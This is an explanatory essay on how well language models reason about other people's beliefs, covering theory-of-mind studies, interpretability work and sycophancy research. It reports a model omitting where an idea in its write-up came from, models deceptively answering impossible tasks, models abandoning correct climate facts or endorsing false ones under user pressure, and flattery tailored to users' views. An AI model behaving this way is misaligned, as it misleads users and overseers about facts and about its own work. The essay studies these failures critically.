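Newer models did better on the task, though they probably had the published method in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of that method, and it didn't mention in its write-up where the idea came from. This is a single task, and models are improving quickly, but other tests of open-ended work have had similar results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) gave models the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The models completed all the engineering without help but made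 no substantial progress on the questions.

Epoch AI has since tried six models on real tasks from its own office. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

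## What models grasp of other people and of the conversation

Writing a good research report depends partly on working out what readers don't know, such as how many times the researcher repeated a training run. The fourth step of the popular claim is that language models lack this kind of social reasoning.

Social reasoning often relies on situation modelling, which means keeping track of who did what as a story or conversation unfolds. For instance, a reader of a detective novel has to remember that the butler left before the shot to realise that he can't know who fired it. A chatbot that loses track may attribute one person's remark to another when it summarises a meeting. That would be an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the transcript in the prompt.

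### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

Psychologists call the ability to track other people's mental states "theory of mind". They often test it in children with false-belief tasks, in which a character believes something that the child knows is false.

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave language models tasks of this kind. In one, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn that is labelled "chocolate", and she reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes two sentences, each in a separate session. In the first, Sam opens the bag and sees what is inside, so the right word is "popcorn". In the second, she phones a friend to say what she has just found, and the right word is "chocolate" because that is what she believes is in the bag. A model that tracked only the contents, or only copied the label, would give the same word both times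 and get one sentence wrong. GPT-4 got both right in all 1,000 attempts.

Kosinski also showed GPT-4 the story one sentence at a time. Before the story began, the model usually predicted that Sam would phone about a bag of money. After the first sentence, which mentions only the popcorn, it predicted popcorn 98.8% of the time. By the end, it always predicted chocolate. The model's prediction therefore changed as the story gave Sam a reason to hold a false belief.

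### Small changes that broke the early successes

The first version of the study, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (March 2023), reported that a version of GPT-3 from January 2022 solved 70% of 40 false-belief tasks, about as many as a six-year-old. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) then tested the newer GPT-3.5 on slightly altered stories. The table shows how likely the model was to write "chocolate" in two sentences about a character named Sam: one about what she believes is in a bag, and one about what she loves eating, given that she is happy to have found the bag. In all the altered stories, Sam has good reason to think the bag contains popcorn, or at least no reason to think it contains chocolate.

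| Story | "Chocolate" as Sam's belief | "Chocolate" as what she loves eating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 82% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes it | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |

The model seems to have relied on the label regardless of what it could have meant to Sam. The transparent bag is a partial exception, because GPT-3.5 preferred "popcorn" in the second sentence. Ullman first reported a failure in this case too, but traced it to an extra space in the prompt. The ability seems to have been fragile, since a stray space could change the answer.

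Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. Someone who can multiply 5 by 5 and 3 by 7, but doesn't know how to multiply 213 by 261, has probably memorised a times table.

Kosinski responded by making the test much stricter. Each task now included three control stories in which the character's belief is true, for example because Sam looks in the bag or a cousin tells her what it contains. A second set of stories swapped the contents and labels. Each task therefore had eight stories, each with two sentences to complete, and a model had to complete all 16 correctly to solve the task. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%, again about as many as a six-year-old.

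The all-or-nothing rule may exaggerate the gap between the models. If a model's errors were independent, it would need to get about 90% of the individual sentences right to solve 20% of the tasks, and about 98% to solve 75%. Errors probably cluster in the harder stories, so these figures are rough. GPT-4 was still clearly more reliable, and it passed controls very similar to the changes that had made GPT-3.5 fail.

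The altered stories may also be less trivial than Ullman's title suggests. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave similar alterations to 757 people, who failed on half of them. GPT models did poorly too. Some of the changes involve physical facts, such as glass being transparent, so a wrong answer doesn't always come from a failure to think about the character's beliefs.

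### Why GPT-4 failed to recognise a faux pas

Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with a total of 1,907 people on published tests, adding new items to guard against memorised answers. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, and better on irony, hints and stories about misdirection and other complicated motives. It did worse than people only at recognising a faux pas, a remark that offends because the speaker doesn't know something.

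In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes that Jill will replace them. When asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 typically replied that the story didn't make this clear. The expected answer is no. Only 2 of 349 answers from the GPT models said that the speaker knew.

The researchers then asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 got every story right, so it could already make the inference but had tended not to commit to it.

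LLaMA2 got nearly perfect scores on the original test, but the expected answer is always no. The researchers therefore wrote new stories in which the remark suggested that the speaker knew, that the speaker didn't know, or neither. LLaMA2 responded in much the same way to the neutral stories as to those in which the speaker probably knew, which suggests that it was biased towards assuming ignorance. GPT-4 distinguished all three kinds. It was unsure in 42 of 90 answers about the neutral stories, whereas people were unsure in only 28 of 303. Since those stories contain no evidence either way, GPT-4's answers were arguably better.

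Strachan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucination made GPT-4 overcautious. They couldn't test this because they had no version of the model without that training. If they are right, this caution made the model look socially inept.

### Right answers by a different route

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think that the two sides of the dispute often mean different things by theory of mind. Researchers who credit models with it usually point out that the models give the same answers as people. Critics use altered stories to argue that the models don't compute the answers as people do. Both can be right, because a system can give the same answers by a different method. For example, a robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot would pass a test of whether animals recognise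 themselves in a mirror, without recognising itself.

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked for the computation inside two open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B. They compared stories about beliefs with two kinds of task that have the same structure but involve no minds. In one, a scene changes after somebody photographs it, and the model must report what the photograph shows. The other uses the programming language Python, in which a program can either make a separate copy of a list or give the same list a second name. If the original list changes, the copy keeps its old contents, much as Sam keeps her old belief.

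To see which attention heads changed the answer, the researchers inserted each head's output from one prompt into a matching prompt, one head at a time. In Qwen, heads in layers 29 to 35 responded to whether the belief, photograph or copy still matched the current situation, and these were largely the same heads in all three tasks. Heads in later layers then retrieved the old or new location, depending on whether there was a match. When the researchers added the signal that marks an outdated photograph to stories about beliefs, it pushed the model towards the other location as strongly as the belief stories' own signal did.

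The overlap was incomplete, since on the Python tasks the signal from belief stories had 36% of the effect of the signal from Python. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have mechanisms specifically for beliefs. People apparently do, because one region of the human brain responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs.

These models probably solve simple false-belief tasks without the specialised system that people use. They keep track of whether a record is out of date, and a belief is one kind of record, rather than just repeating memorised stories about Sally and Anne, the characters in the classic version. This is enough to solve the task about Sam and the popcorn, but may not be enough when the model also has to predict what Sam will do.

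### From a belief to an action

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested these two abilities separately. One of their question sets, SimpleToM, has three questions for each story. Suppose that a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. A model would first have to say whether the shopper knows this, then whether the shopper will pay or complain, and finally whether paying was reasonable. (The example is invented.)

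Llama-3.1-8B got 99.4% of the first kind of question right, but only 28.9% of the second. Each question has two options, so random guessing would score 50%, and the model's errors on the second kind were therefore systematic. A plausible explanation is that it predicted what someone who knew all the facts would do, even though it had just answered correctly that the character didn't know them.

A reminder to consider the character's mental state raised the score from 28.9% to 63.2%. Much of the failure therefore came from not using the belief, although 63.2% is still not far above guessing. Performance on the third kind of question was harder to improve. Adding a solved example to the prompt raised the score for predicting behaviour to 66%, but the score for judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14%. Another question set, DynToM, follows mental states that change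 from scene to scene. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20B scored 13% on it, about what random guessing would achieve with seven or eight options.

These are small models, but larger ones have related weaknesses. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o's social inferences are consistent with each other. Someone who infers from a man's trip to the fridge that he is hungry should also expect a hungry man to go to the fridge. GPT-4o's predictions of actions from mental states were unrelated to its inferences of mental states from actions. Sahin and colleagues cite a test by Sclar and others that generates stories in which characters come and go, talk and move things around, and searches for the stories on which models do worst. GPT-4o's accuracy on those stories fell to 9%. That is a worst case, not its typical accuracy, and errors in tracking events may explain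 it as much as errors in understanding people.

Newer models do better when they have to spell out what characters believe. In one set of scores on false-belief stories from *OmniToM* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96, GPT-5 scored 89, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 55. None of these studies included the leading models of late 2026. This evidence suggests that models apply social reasoning unreliably rather than lack it.

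### Questions that contain a mistake

A model could accept a false premise, as in the question about Marie Curie's third Nobel Prize, because it fails to recognize what the user believes. It can correct the user only if it has learned that she won only two and detects that the user thinks otherwise. Detecting this is much like a false-belief task, except that the person with the false belief is the one asking the question.

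Asking the model directly how many prizes Curie won can help separate the two requirements. If it gets the number wrong, better social reasoning won't fix the error. If it answers "two" but still gives a date for a third prize, it has failed to use information it has, as Llama did with the characters' beliefs.

Even then, training may be the cause. OpenAI's questions about missing charts also rested on a false premise, and rewarding the model for admitting that a task was impossible made deceptive answers much rarer. Those rewards taught the model when to object, which is a narrower skill than understanding other people.

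### Misjudging what the user needs

A statement can be true in general but false for the person who reads it. Prescriptions cost money in England but are free in Scotland. If a user in Glasgow asks what a prescription will cost and the chatbot quotes the English charge, it has misinformed them, even if that charge is correct for England. Full Fact found errors of this type in its tests.

Better social reasoning would help directly here. A pharmacist who couldn't tell where a caller lived would ask, or would give both answers. To do the same, the model only needs to detect that the answer depends on something the user hasn't mentioned, which requires no new facts about prescriptions.

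A model might also misunderstand what the user wants and treat every question as a demand for an answer. But GPT-4 didn't do this when asked about Lisa and the curtains. It left a yes-or-no question open, then chose an answer when the researchers asked only what was more likely. Stated penalties for mistakes had a similar effect on GPT-5 and Grok 4. These models can respond to signs of how much certainty the user requires, but most users give none.

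### When the user objects

A chatbot may also give a correct answer and then abandon it because the user disagrees. Researchers call this sycophancy, a term that also covers flattery and other excessive agreement. UNESCO and University College London measured it in a report on climate information released at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026.

*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that the whole project covered up to 33 models, nine sets of climate and environmental data and 656 questions about climate policy. *AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026), a UN News article, describes the test of sycophancy. The researchers took questions that 15 models had answered correctly and challenged the answers in stages, first simply disagreeing, then claiming to be experts, and finally presenting made-up evidence. Every model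 gave way, and accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

News reports differ on how many models endorsed false climate claims under pressure. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, writes that every model ended up confirming false statements, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Global Issues reports that every model gave way, but says only that "some" endorsed such claims. Withdrawing a correct answer is a smaller failure than asserting its opposite, and is not clearly a hallucination.

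Every model changed some of its correct answers but kept most of them, even when the researchers invented evidence against them. The fall of 31 to 35 points suggests that roughly a third of the correct answers changed. About eight in ten of those changes came at the first sign of disagreement, so perhaps a quarter of all the correct answers changed after a bare objection. The effect is still large compared with the gap between English and Swahili in a separate test of languages, which was only about ten points.

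Some willingness to reconsider is reasonable, because users are sometimes right. Suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer, and users object to 20% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, an objection changes the odds that the answer is right from 9 to 1 to

9 × (0.20 / 0.80) = 2.25 to 1

The model should now be about 69% sure, so it should say that it is less certain but keep its answer. An objection would justify a reversal only if it were more than nine times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one. The role of carbon dioxide warrants far more than 90% confidence, and a user's bare disagreement is hardly evidence against it.

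The models had just given the right answers, so missing knowledge can't easily explain these errors. The models seem to have trouble responding appropriately when the user disagrees.

### Pleasing people and understanding them

A model's sycophancy could mean that it has no grasp of other people, or that training has made it sensitive to them and taught it to please. The best evidence for the second reading is an experiment by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher, described in the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026). They retrained five models to sound warmer and compared each with its original version. The warm versions made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Because each pair began as the same model, the retraining must have caused the difference.

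Users may also reward flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. (If people approved of 40% of a set of actions, such a model would approve of about 60%.) In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict. The Decoder reports that participants still preferred such models. According to the study, as quoted by Associated Press (2026), this creates "perverse incentives for sycophancy to persist".

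These results are about models approving of what users have done, which is different from agreeing with a false statement about the world. The same training could cause both, but a model that tells a user they were right to lie to a partner hasn't necessarily said anything false.

The UNESCO results alone aren't enough to choose between the two readings. Backing down when a user objects takes almost no insight, since a simple program could apologise whenever a message contained the word "wrong". Tailoring a falsehood to a particular user takes more. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025) reports a test by the campaign group Global Witness, whose researchers posed as users with different outlooks. When a user seemed hostile to science, Grok gave false information and climate conspiracy theories that matched the user's apparent beliefs. To do this, the model had to detect what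 the user believed.

The second reading therefore explains more of the evidence. A flattering model has often correctly predicted what people like to hear, but it gives this too much weight relative to the truth and the user's longer-term interests. Training that made models better at understanding people, but still rewarded the same behavior, could make sycophancy worse.

### Facts that no social skill can supply

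Better social reasoning would do little to prevent the most familiar hallucinations, such as a made-up birthday for a stranger or an invented citation. For example, a model could infer that a judge will look up every case in a legal filing. That is a good reason not to invent cases, but the inference wouldn't help the model distinguish real cases from invented ones.

A model could still use social reasoning to estimate how much a mistake would harm the user, and so how certain an answer should be before the model gives it. But to act on this, the model would also need a reliable measure of its own accuracy.
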